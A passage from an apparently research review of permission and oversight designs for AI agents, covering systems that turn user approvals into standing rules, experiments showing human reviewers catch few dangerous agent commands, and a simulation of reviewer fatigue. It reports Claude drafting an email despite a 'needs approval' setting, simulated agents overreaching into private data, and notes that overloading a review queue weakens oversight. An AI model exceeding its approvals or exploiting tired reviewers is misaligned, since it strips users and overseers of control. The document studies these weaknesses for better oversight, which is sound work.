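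ARIEL reuses a verdict only if the old and new requests differ in at most one item. Suppose a user approved sharing their full Social Security number with a bank to open an account. If the same bank later requests only part of the number for the same purpose, the earlier approval entails approval of the new request. Refusals work in the opposite direction, so refusing to share part of the number entails refusing to share all of it. A tax official's request for the number would differ in both recipient and purpose, so ARIEL would not reuse the bank decision.

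Most comparisons are less obvious than comparing part of a number with the whole, so a language model builds a ranking for each item, such as types of data by sensitivity or recipients by how far this user trusts them. It bases the rankings on the user's past verdicts first, and on general social norms where those verdicts give no guidance. An approval then extends to requests at the same level or lower, and a refusal to those at the same level or higher. If the past verdicts that apply conflict, ARIEL follows the majority. It asks the user when there is a tie or when no past verdict applies.

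A careless approval can affect ARIEL in two ways. Suppose a user lets the agent share their location with a housemate without really reading the request. ARIEL stores the approval as a case, and may also rank housemates as more trusted. It could then use the user's approval of sharing contacts with their parents as grounds for sharing contacts with the housemate too.

The researchers tested ARIEL on existing surveys in which 500 people had judged requests from smart-home assistants and 302 had judged requests for student records. For each person, ARIEL used 60 answers as history and predicted ten others. The researchers measured its performance with the F1 score for approvals, which combines the share of predicted approvals that were right with the share of real approvals that the system found. On student records, ARIEL scored 84.8% with OpenAI's GPT-5 as its language model. GPT-5 scored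 74.0% when it read the same 60 answers and decided every request itself.

ARIEL left almost half of those requests, 1,417 of 3,020, for the user to decide. On the requests ARIEL answered, GPT-5 alone scored 82.0%. About three quarters of ARIEL's advantage therefore came from leaving out the harder requests, and the rest from better reasoning about the ones it answered. Its main strength is sending doubtful cases back to a person, which is still useful because GPT-5 rarely abstained when the researchers gave it the option.

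The researchers also examined 20 of ARIEL's mistakes. Ten came from faulty ladders, often because a recipient such as a housemate appeared only once or twice in the history. Five came from placing an item on the wrong rung. In the other five, the person's decisions conflicted, and entailment depends on those decisions following a consistent order. One person refused to share bank details with an assistant's finance add-on for making transactions, then approved sharing the same details with no purpose stated.

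ARIEL also cannot detect when a user's preferences change, so an old verdict counts as much as a recent one. Flemings and colleagues suggest occasionally referring some requests back to the user.

### Predicting the next answer

A looser design can apply earlier decisions to a new request even when they don't logically settle it. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant by deciding which of their data it could share. Participants could answer "always share" or "never share", or give a yes or no for that occasion only. The researchers then built a program to predict the "always" and "never" answers.

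The program uses a language model to predict a user's next answer from their past choices, age, education and attitudes to privacy. It also uses collaborative filtering to suggest what people with similar records would choose. An approval can therefore influence any later request that the model treats as similar, including requests for kinds of data the user has never considered.

Collaborative filtering also means that one user's approvals can help release a stranger's data, even though neither has seen the other's decisions. When the filtering gave a wrong suggestion, the language model tended to follow it.

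| Past queries available for each user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.9% |
| 1 to 4 | 77.7% |
| 4 to 16 | 85.1% |

The score rises most between no history and one to four queries, so a few early answers have a large effect on what the program does later. But 5,244 of the 7,563 answers (69%) were approvals, so a program that approved everything would have scored 69%, slightly more than the model without any history. With the full history, the program still approved 15.2% of the requests that users had refused.

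Accuracy rose to 94.4% when Wu and colleagues kept only the program's high-confidence predictions. These covered 25.9% of requests, so users would still answer about three prompts in four. People who decide differently in different areas of life are especially hard to predict. Accuracy was 49% for one participant who shared health and travel data freely but guarded financial and social data.

Withdrawing an approval is awkward in such a system. A user can overrule a prediction but has no saved rule to delete. The original approval remains one example among many, and neither the user nor an auditor can easily tell which later releases depended on it.

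### Asking less often after repeated approvals

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent of the same name that predicts whether the developer using it would approve an action, and uses the prediction to decide whether to ask. The prediction comes from logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a score between 0 and 1. The 13 features include the size of a code change, how risky that type of change is, whether it touches security, and how many similar actions the developer has approved or denied. Hedwig adjusts the weights after each decision and saves them separately for each code repository.

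An action that scores above 0.90 runs silently and appears only in a summary at the end of the session. One that scores between 0.20 and 0.90 also runs, with a line that marks it for later inspection. Hedwig stops to request approval only when the score is below 0.20. An action with a score of 0.25 would therefore run even though the model predicts that approval is unlikely. Separate checks can still stop it, including fixed prohibitions and a review of plans that affect several files.

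The following example is illustrative, with invented numbers and a single feature, the number *a* of similar actions approved so far. The score is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *wa*))

where *b* is a starting level and *w* is the weight on past approvals. After each approval, the program moves both numbers in proportion to how far the score fell short of 1:

*b* ← *b* + 0.1 × (1 − *p*)

*w* ← *w* + 0.1 × (1 − *p*) × *a*

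Suppose *b* starts at −2 and *w* at 0.3, and the agent proposes the same kind of edit three times.

| Request | Past approvals (*a*) | *b* | *w* | Score (*p*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | −2.00 | 0.30 | 0.12 | Asks; developer approves |
| Second | 1 | −1.91 | 0.30 | 0.17 | Asks; developer approves |
| Third | 2 | −1.83 | 0.38 | 0.26 | Runs, marked for inspection |

After two approvals, the agent makes the third edit without asking, even though the developer never said "always". Each approval raised the score both by adding to the count and by shifting the numbers that turn the count into a score. Once the agent stops asking, the developer has fewer chances to refuse, so new evidence against the rule accumulates more slowly.

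In this simplified version, a four-second approval affects the numbers as much as a careful one. Hedwig itself also records how carefully a developer reviews changes, which might help distinguish them, but its evaluation did not test this.

If a developer has approved at least 90% of past actions overall, Hedwig treats this as a sign that they want fewer check-ins and skips its review of low-risk plans. It still reviews plans that involve security-sensitive files or certain other warning signs. Anthropic reports an approval rate above 90% for Claude Code, so the average user would qualify. Both the perfect reviewer and the random one in the earlier example of 1,000 uploads would also qualify. A rule that treats a high approval rate as trust will reduce oversight for people who have stopped paying attention, who might have benefited most from a better prompt.

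Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two invented developers, one cautious and one permissive. They wrote 20 decisions for each and replayed each set three times to train the model. Hedwig then carried out two small programming tasks with 11 write operations in total, checking in six times for the cautious developer and four times for the permissive one. The researchers used a language model to judge how many check-ins were needed under each developer's stated preferences, which came to four for the cautious developer and none for the permissive one. Hedwig made all four, while Claude Code, with the cautious preferences in an instruction file, made two.

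Each condition was run only once, so this shows little more than that the mechanism can respond to a history. A separate illustration in the paper is puzzling because, if the paper's explanation of the signs is right, the weight on risky types of change moved towards automatic approval for the cautious developer and away from it for the permissive one. Elsewhere the paper treats a positive shift as a penalty on risky changes, so that explanation may be wrong.

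Hedwig lets a developer list the preferences it has inferred and, with a single command, revoke trust in one topic, such as changes to a program's public interface. Hedwig then asks about every such change, regardless of past approvals, and keeps the preferences it has inferred about other topics.

### How common these designs are

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed systems that let individual users set permissions for agents. The sample includes Wu and colleagues' predictor but not ConLeash, ARIEL or Hedwig. By the survey's descriptions, at least five of the 21 turn a decision made during one task into policy for later tasks. Others use rules that users write beforehand, or have a model guess suitable permissions from the user's request. One system, PRUDENTIA, prompts the user every time.

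AgentGuardian, by Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026), derives rules from an agent's behavior during a trial phase rather than from individual approvals. The soundness of each rule therefore depends on how well someone supervised the trial.

Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Two others update their rules based on users' choices and offer no way to prevent or reverse the update. Michael and Roesner observe that such a design treats a single decision as valid in all future circumstances.

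The researchers also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Commercial products generally did better at letting users change permissions. Among the exceptions was Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, which gave users no way to revoke access to a folder. New sessions started without the old permission, but earlier sessions stayed in the app's history and regained it when reopened. As far as the researchers could tell, users could end the access permanently only by changing operating system settings or uninstalling the app.

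Anthropic's Claude chatbot repeatedly created an email draft without asking, even though its "needs approval" setting was on. When the researchers asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, by contrast, asked about every action that needed permission, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. Products can evidently work without turning approvals into rules, but they then prompt users much more often.

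### Whose rule it is, and whether it is a good one

Where a design does convert approvals, the software reuses a release because its developers built it to, so the third step from hold to policy doesn't depend on a busy colleague or on deference to precedent. Whether the result counts as de facto policy depends partly on what the user saw. Someone who picks "everything under `/project/src/`" in ConLeash has chosen a rule with a visible scope, even if they chose it hastily. A developer who approves two edits in Hedwig and hears nothing about the third hasn't chosen a rule, even though one now applies to their agent.

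The accuracy figures all measure how closely a system matches people's decisions or preferences, not whether its rules are good. ConLeash's benchmark compares its decisions with earlier consent, ARIEL and Wu and colleagues' program are designed to match people's own answers, and the judge in Hedwig's test applied each invented developer's preferences. If a reviewer releases all 1,000 uploads in a queue, including 30 harmful ones, a program that learns to release everything will also release those 30 and still match the reviewer's decisions 100% of the time.

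Wu and colleagues' data suggest that people often make poor choices about what to share. The researchers listed in advance which data each task required, and all but 3% of participants shared more than a task needed at least once. When participants mistakenly believed that data was necessary, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A program that predicted those answers perfectly would keep sharing the unnecessary data. Scoring its decisions against the researchers' list, which is a more independent standard, would show how often automation repeats a user's mistake.

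## Experiments and a simulation of reviewers under load

Software that reuses approvals can be no better than the approvals it stores. In August 2026, Anthropic and the researcher Ting Yan each reported experiments on how often people refuse requests they should refuse. Anthropic's testers stopped about 14% of dangerous commands. Yan's participants, when asked to approve each action separately, stopped about 60% of the actions that went beyond the agent's task.

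### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic reported its experiment when it made auto mode, its automated reviewer, the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

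Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused to approve their command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed only 6 that they had refused.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

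These testers would have been a poor backstop for automated checks, a role often proposed for people. They caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through, about 5%. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. A reviewer who saw only the commands a classifier flagged as doubtful might do better than these testers, who saw every prompt.

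Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two percentages come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been readier to approve things from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in the late group or how it decided when to make the swap. Fatigue is a plausible cause of the drop, but a tester who has just seen 50 harmless prompts also has reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

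There were enough testers that chance has little effect on the overall figure, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 11.5% to 15.7%. The setting is a bigger concern because the testers were not working in their own codebases. A destructive command threatened nothing of theirs, and some may have assumed that a test environment couldn't be harmed. Developers protecting their own work might refuse more often, but they might also refuse less often because nobody is evaluating them.

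Each tester got only one planted command, so the results also leave open whether one tester in seven read prompts carefully and would have caught nearly every dangerous command, or whether every tester had about a one-in-seven chance of noticing. The difference matters to an organisation with a staffed queue, because in the first case it could find the careful reviewers and give them the risky requests.

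Anthropic was also testing its own product. It designed auto mode to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and a list of clearly dangerous commands probably contains many such actions. This overlap casts more doubt on the 89% than on the 13.6%. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers or auto mode refused in the experiment, and a classifier that blocks too much would also score well on a test containing only dangerous commands. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

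Even with these limits, the result matters for precedent. As before, *s* is the share of harmless actions that reviewers release and *b* is the share of harmful actions they release. A release multiplies the odds that an action was harmless by *s* / *b*. For Anthropic's testers, *b* was 0.864, so the ratio could not exceed 1 / 0.864, or about 1.16, even if they released every harmless command. If 3% of held actions are harmful, a release by a reviewer with that maximum ratio lowers the chance that the action was harmful from 3% to about 2.6%. A second reviewer who finds `billing.log` in the history and assumes it is safe because it was released would be relying on almost no evidence.

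### Three ways to supervise an assistant

Yan's study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, concerns people who don't work in software. The 113 participants, all living in the United States, supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning that they went beyond what the user had asked:

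- calling the airport to confirm the flight
- adding $12 travel insurance
- permanently deleting an old work timesheet
- reading recent bank transactions
- posting publicly that the user was travelling
- buying a $25 lounge pass
- reading private messages

Yan compared three permission designs. In the first, participants approved or denied every action. In the second, a language model sorted the actions in advance. Eight ran without being shown to the participant, and ten, including all seven cases of overreach, were referred to the participant. In the third, participants began by setting a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

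| | Approve each action | Model reviews first | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved, when a prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who set rules in advance were worse protected than those who did not, and their rules show how this happened. Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories. The rules therefore sent 199 of the 245 overreach attempts back to participants as prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. Another 15 attempts ran under "allow" rules, so of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when prompted.

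The "ask" setting leaves each decision to the approval prompt, so it can be less cautious than it looks. Before the simulated day, participants answered questions about similar actions, including whether an assistant should ever post about them unasked. Yan found 56 cases in which someone answered "never", later set the rule to "ask", and then faced a prompt for that kind of action. In 24 of the 56 cases, they approved it, contradicting what they had said earlier in the same session. An auditor who read only the saved rules would see a user who wanted to consider each public post, but the approvals determined what the assistant did.

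The study can't establish why people approved. Some may have legitimately changed their minds and decided that travel insurance was a good idea. Participants in all three designs reported feeling in control, and their ratings didn't differ reliably between designs, so the people with the weakest protection didn't notice that it was weaker.

### How far the comparison holds

People who wrote their own rules approved 67% of overreach prompts, compared with 40% for people who reviewed each action. This gap does not by itself show that writing rules makes people more lenient, because the two percentages cover different cases. People who reviewed each action answered a prompt for every overreach action, while people with rules answered one only where they had written "ask". Those most opposed to an action had often written "never", so they were not counted.

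Under user-written rules, 23 people saw the prompt about private messages, and 17 of them (74%) approved it. Ten others had forbidden access to private information in their rules, and two had allowed it, so the assistant read the messages of 19 of the 35 people (54%). Among people who were asked to approve each action, the figure was 35%. Selection in who saw the prompt therefore explains part of the gap, but not all of it. The same adjustment across all seven actions reduces the gap from about 26 percentage points to about 20.

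The adjusted 20-point difference in overreach blocked between user-written rules and approving each action is the study's firmest result. User-written rules also blocked 14.5 points less overreach than the design with model review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The more tests a study runs, the more likely it is to find a difference by chance. The Holm correction compensates by raising each p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the designs were equally good. After Yan applied it across six tests, the p-value was 0.009 for the comparison with approving each action, below the usual limit of 0.05, and 0.068 for the comparison with model review.

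Also, 19 of the 35 participants with user-written rules were not randomly assigned. Yan's software first assigned people to the three designs at random, but only 16 of the first 94 usable participants ended up with user-written rules. Yan then recruited more people for that design alone. Among the first 94, the rules blocked 25 points less overreach than approving each action did, so the later recruits did not create the result.

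The figure of 16 is itself odd, because chance would very rarely produce a group that small if the three designs were equally likely. People may have quit more often when the study began by asking them to write rules, in which case those who finished were not a random third of those who started. Yan's data cover only completed sessions, so they can't rule this out.

### Are harmful requests missed because they are rare?

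Both studies used simulated work with no real consequences, so low stakes alone can't explain why people caught 60% of the unwanted actions in one and 14% in the other. The most obvious difference between the studies is how often a request deserved refusal. This happened 7 times in 18 for Yan's participants who approved everything, and once per session for Anthropic's testers.

Psychologists studying visual search have described a low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked people to look for targets in images somewhat like those that baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007).

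To test whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening. They spread these over nine months, so that only about 1% of the cases radiologists read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were visible enough that all six radiologists found them in the laboratory. The two settings differed in more than prevalence, but this study is the nearest medical equivalent to planting a dangerous command among routine ones.

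Detection can fall much further when a target is even rarer. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* draws on millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, the detection rate was 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% for those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that professional airport screeners are also susceptible to missing rare targets.

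A rough calculation shows whether an effect of this size could explain the gap between Anthropic's result and Yan's. Percentage falls from different starting points are hard to compare, so the table converts each fall into standard deviations on a normal curve and then applies it to Yan's 60%.

| Setting | Caught when common | Caught when rare | Yan's 60% after the same fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe's image search, 50% and 1% | 93% | 70% | 24% |
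| Mammograms, 50% and 1% | 88% | 70% | 34% |
| Airport Scanner, over 1% and under 0.15% | 92% | 27% | 4% |

Anthropic's 13.6% falls inside this range. The laboratory and hospital results would explain much of the gap, but not all of it. The Airport Scanner result would be more than enough to explain it, although a tester who sees one dangerous command in a session of several dozen prompts is closer to the 1% condition than to 0.15%.

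### Reluctance to refuse, or failure to see the danger

The visual-search research also suggests a sharper test. Signal detection theory divides a reviewer's performance into two parts. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and the criterion is how much evidence of harm they need before refusing. If *H* is the share of harmful requests refused and *F* the share of harmless ones refused, then

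sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion: *c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher *c* means a reviewer who is slower to refuse anything.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, observers were much less willing to report one. Their criterion rose by about 1.8 standard deviations on the scale used to pool the studies, but their sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not change reliably. The smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, which may mean that journals favoured striking results, so 1.8 could be too high. Even so, the pattern suggests that if rarity explains the difference between the two experiments, Anthropic's testers should have been less willing to refuse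 any action but no worse at recognising danger.

Yan's participants who approved each action refused about 60% of overreaching actions and 6% of necessary ones, which gives a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 1.8. If Anthropic's testers, who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, were equally sensitive, they would have refused only about 0.2% of harmless prompts. If they refused 3% of harmless prompts, the rate at which Claude Code users refuse prompts in general, their *d′* was about 0.8. They would then have been much worse than Yan's participants at telling dangerous commands from safe ones, and the rarity of dangerous commands couldn't alone explain the difference. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing how many harmless prompts the testers refused.

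Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when observers learned after each trial whether they had been right, perhaps because observers learn from a long run of confirmed "nothing there" answers that targets are scarce. In some classification tasks without feedback, observers shift the other way and count more borderline cases as targets. Someone who approves an agent's command rarely learns whether the approval was a mistake, so laboratory studies with feedback may overstate the effect of rarity on approvals.

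Yan's data offer little support for the rarity explanation. Overreach made up 39% of the prompts for people asked to approve every action and 70% for those with model review. If the explanation were right, the second group should have refused more readily, but it blocked slightly less. But both rates are high, and people may have trusted requests more because they knew a model was involved, so the comparison is only weak evidence about a rate near 1%.

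The visual-search studies also reach different conclusions about why observers miss targets. Fleck and Mitroff had 20 people search for a tool among pictures of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Those who could not revise their answers missed 10% of tools when half the displays contained one and 31% when only 2% did. Those who could press a key to correct the previous answer missed 4% and 10%, and the effect of rarity was no longer statistically reliable. Many observers had seen the tool but had already pressed the key for "absent". A developer who answers "yes" fifty times in a row could easily make the same slip, and may be unable to undo a deletion once it has run.

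*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) points to a different cause. Its 60 participants searched for a letter T among Ls, and after a quarter of the searches they had to say whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. Motivation seems to matter too, since *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found a smaller effect among people who were more interested in the task itself. Paid testers working on someone else's code may have had little such interest.

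### What the prompts showed, and what people were there to do

The two experiments differed in more than rarity. Yan's participants only had to decide what the assistant could do, and they spent about eight seconds on each decision. Anthropic's testers were taking part in a coding study, so each prompt interrupted another task.

The prompts also differed. Yan described every action in plain words, with the amount or recipient where there was one. A description such as "Read your private messages" takes no expertise to understand. Claude Code shows the command itself by default. Wang and colleagues note that technical users can judge raw commands but that other people typically can't. Professional testers should mostly be technical users, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that a complex one-line command can be hard to interpret.

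An experiment with a fixed rate of harmful requests shows how much the prompt can matter. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 agent actions each, half of them unsafe. Many of the unsafe actions were harmful only because of an earlier step. In one scenario, a user wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor, who is an approved recipient. Each group of 20 volunteers saw a different prompt.

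| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised to state the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Better information cut unsafe approvals by more than half, even though unsafe actions were just as common. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Organising the same facts around their consequence may have helped further, but Hossain and colleagues' 95% interval for that step runs from a fall of about 20 points to a rise of about 4. The fuller prompts also took about twice as long to answer, and a volunteer with 12 decisions can spare the time more easily than a developer with a hundred.

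Finally, catching a request meant different things in the two studies. Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous, while the assistant in Yan's study overstepped its authority, sometimes in ways people welcomed. Of the people asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport, which does no obvious harm. Excluding that call, they blocked about 68% of the overreach. They stopped mild intrusions far more often than Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands, so the severity of a request can't have determined whether people noticed it. Rarity, an absorbing task and hard-to-read prompts could each have contributed to the gap, and only an experiment that varied them one at a time could measure how much each mattered.

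### A simulated reviewer with limited capacity

If reviewers get worse as they answer more prompts, then asking them about everything may be a mistake. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, worked this out in a simulation. A program gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100, runs those below a chosen threshold and sends the rest to a reviewer. The reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of catching a dangerous action, depends on how many requests they have had so far (ℓ) and on their capacity (*C*):

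*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

The reviewer is perfect up to capacity, loses two percentage points with each further request, and never falls below 20%. For a capacity of 25:

| Requests so far | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 − 0.02 × 0 | 100% |
| 50 | 1 − 0.02 × 25 | 50% |
| 65 | 1 − 0.02 × 40 | 20% |

Suppose an agent proposes 40 harmless actions and then 25 dangerous ones. If the program sends all 65 to this reviewer, the dangerous ones arrive as requests 41 to 65, as the reviewer's reliability falls from 68% to 20%. The reviewer catches about 11 and releases 14. If the program instead runs the 40 harmless actions without asking, the reviewer is still fresh when the dangerous ones arrive and catches all 25. Even if the program ran five dangerous actions by mistake, only those five would get through, compared with 14 when it sends everything.

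The advantage depends on the order of the requests and the accuracy of the program. If the 25 dangerous actions were spread evenly among the harmless ones, a reviewer who saw all 65 actions would release only about six of the dangerous ones. A program that wrongly ran seven would then be worse than no filter.

Turan ran the simulation on 125 actions typical of coding agents, with risk scores from fixed rules and a language model. With a reviewer capacity of 25, the best threshold sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% for sending everything. With a capacity of 50, the best threshold sent 72% and let 22% through, compared with 39% for sending everything. Anyone able to add requests to a queue could exploit this weakness by overloading the reviewer.

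These percentages do not describe a real queue, because Turan chose hard cases and labelled 83 of the 125 actions dangerous. To test how disputable such labels are, Turan had a language model classify the actions in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic reviewer and a strict compliance officer. Agreement among the roles, measured with a multi-rater kappa, was 0.52. In the pragmatic role, the model classified 87 actions as safe, compared with only 45 in the cautious role. These were model personas that Turan had instructed to differ, so their agreement does not show how often or how much human reviewers disagree.

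The fatigue curve is an assumption too. Turan chose its slope and 20% floor instead of fitting them to data from people, and says that the benefit of sending fewer requests follows from assuming a reviewer who tires. The curve depends only on the number of requests. If reviewers also miss dangerous actions more often when those actions are rare, filtering out harmless ones would help in a second way that the simulation leaves out, by making dangerous actions a larger share of what the reviewer sees.

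Anthropic's experiment gives some idea of what a measured curve might look like. The fall from 17% to 5% is a loss of about 70% of the starting level, fairly close to Turan's curve for a capacity of 25. The starting levels are very different, because Turan's fresh reviewer catches everything. In the example above, a fresh reviewer who caught 17% of dangerous actions would still release about 21 of the 25, even if the program had removed every harmless request first.

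## Usage records and interviews from coding agents

By June 2026, 49.5% of the people actively using Claude Code from the command line had written a standing rule that let it run some shell commands (typed instructions that start programs, move files and so on) without asking. Anthropic published this and several other figures from real use when it made auto mode the default. These users were working on their own projects, unlike the testers who refused only 13.6% of planted commands. Because nobody planted commands in the users' projects, the records show what people allowed but seldom whether they should have allowed it.

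### How much the stored rules allow

Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% have a rule that allows an interpreter, a program that runs whatever code it receives. The rule `Bash(python:*)`, for example, allows every command that begins with `python`. A Python program can delete files, read passwords or upload a log, so this rule permits nearly as much as having no check. Someone who wrote it to stop prompts about a test script has also allowed the agent to upload `billing.log` with Python.

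Anthropic doesn't make clear what the 5% and 43% are percentages of. If they refer to all active users, nearly everyone who has written a rule has written a very broad one. If they refer only to people with rules, about 24% of active users have a broad one.

The share of users with a rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. At that pace every active user would have one within a year, so the growth has to slow. A rule, including one written in a hurry, applies until someone deletes it from the settings file, so the share can climb even if people write new rules at a constant rate. The growth therefore doesn't necessarily mean that users are becoming laxer.

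Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have at some point clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used bypass mode, which turns off permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. Measuring how often single approvals become standing rules would require a separate count of "don't ask again" clicks, but the 62% combines those clicks with bypass mode, and the 49.5% covers only rules that people created by hand.

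Rules and bypass mode also affect the 97% approval rate, because the rate excludes actions that run without a prompt. If the least attentive users switched to bypass mode, the approval rate among the rest could fall, and oversight would seem to have improved.

Many users created the blanket rules for convenience, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from March 2026. Claude Code suspends these rules in auto mode because they would let some of the most dangerous commands bypass its classifier. The rules remain in the settings file and apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

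### Prompts and plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task before starting work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely.

They probably do, but a developer may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. In research on how people divide work with Claude, Anthropic found that users make about 70% of the planning decisions in a session but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. People who have left the commands to the agent will have few opinions about them. Many seem to want this arrangement. Of the 21 experienced users of coding agents whom Shukla and colleagues surveyed, 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two more wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

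Reading an agent's plans closely is a poor substitute for reading its commands. A plan to "report the crash to the library's maker" is sensible, but the command that carries it out may upload a log full of customers' names.

In the March article, Anthropic put the approval rate for prompts at 93%. By August it was 97%, so the refusal rate had fallen by more than half, from 7% to 3%. Anthropic doesn't say which users or weeks either figure covers, so the fall may reflect a change in users rather than drift. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026 alone.

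### Codex and Cursor

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar rules among OpenAI's own staff. A "sizable minority" of internal users of Codex, the company's coding agent, allowed every command beginning with `python`. One settings file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another run of the agent with its checks turned off. These users work at the company that makes the agent, so ignorance of the technology is an unlikely explanation.

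OpenAI reports an approval rate for its automated reviewer but not for people. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where Codex can work without asking. The automated reviewer judged the other 720 and approved 713, or 99%. In a separate test, it refused 90.3% of invented cases in which the agent overstepped, for example by transferring data nobody had meant to share. A reviewer with a 99% approval rate can still catch most bad requests, so the main evidence against Claude Code's users is the experiment with planted commands.

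How long an approval lasts differs between products. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the current session. Session approvals don't carry over to later work, but Codex users can also write lasting exceptions into a settings file.

A stored setting doesn't always reflect a deliberate choice. In *Run mode not respected*, a thread on the forum of the AI code editor Cursor, Paul_Boudreaux described setting the agent to ask before running any command that was not on an approved list. When the agent asked to run one command, the prompt included a box labelled "Enable Auto-review" that was already ticked. Clicking "Run" without clearing the box changed the setting for all later work. Cursor said the box was an intentional nudge towards a newer mode that automatically approves only low-risk commands, but conceded that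 the consent wasn't clear enough. The same box caused the problem in a second thread, *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, where a setting seemed to keep reverting by itself.

In these cases a single approval became a general policy without the approver realising. Anyone counting modes in Cursor's records would have concluded that the user preferred automation.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared how often serious harm occurred under manual approval and under auto mode. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had opted in to data use. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking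 a company's entire source code scores 10.

A harmful action of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was higher in the manually approved sessions at every severity level Anthropic tested.

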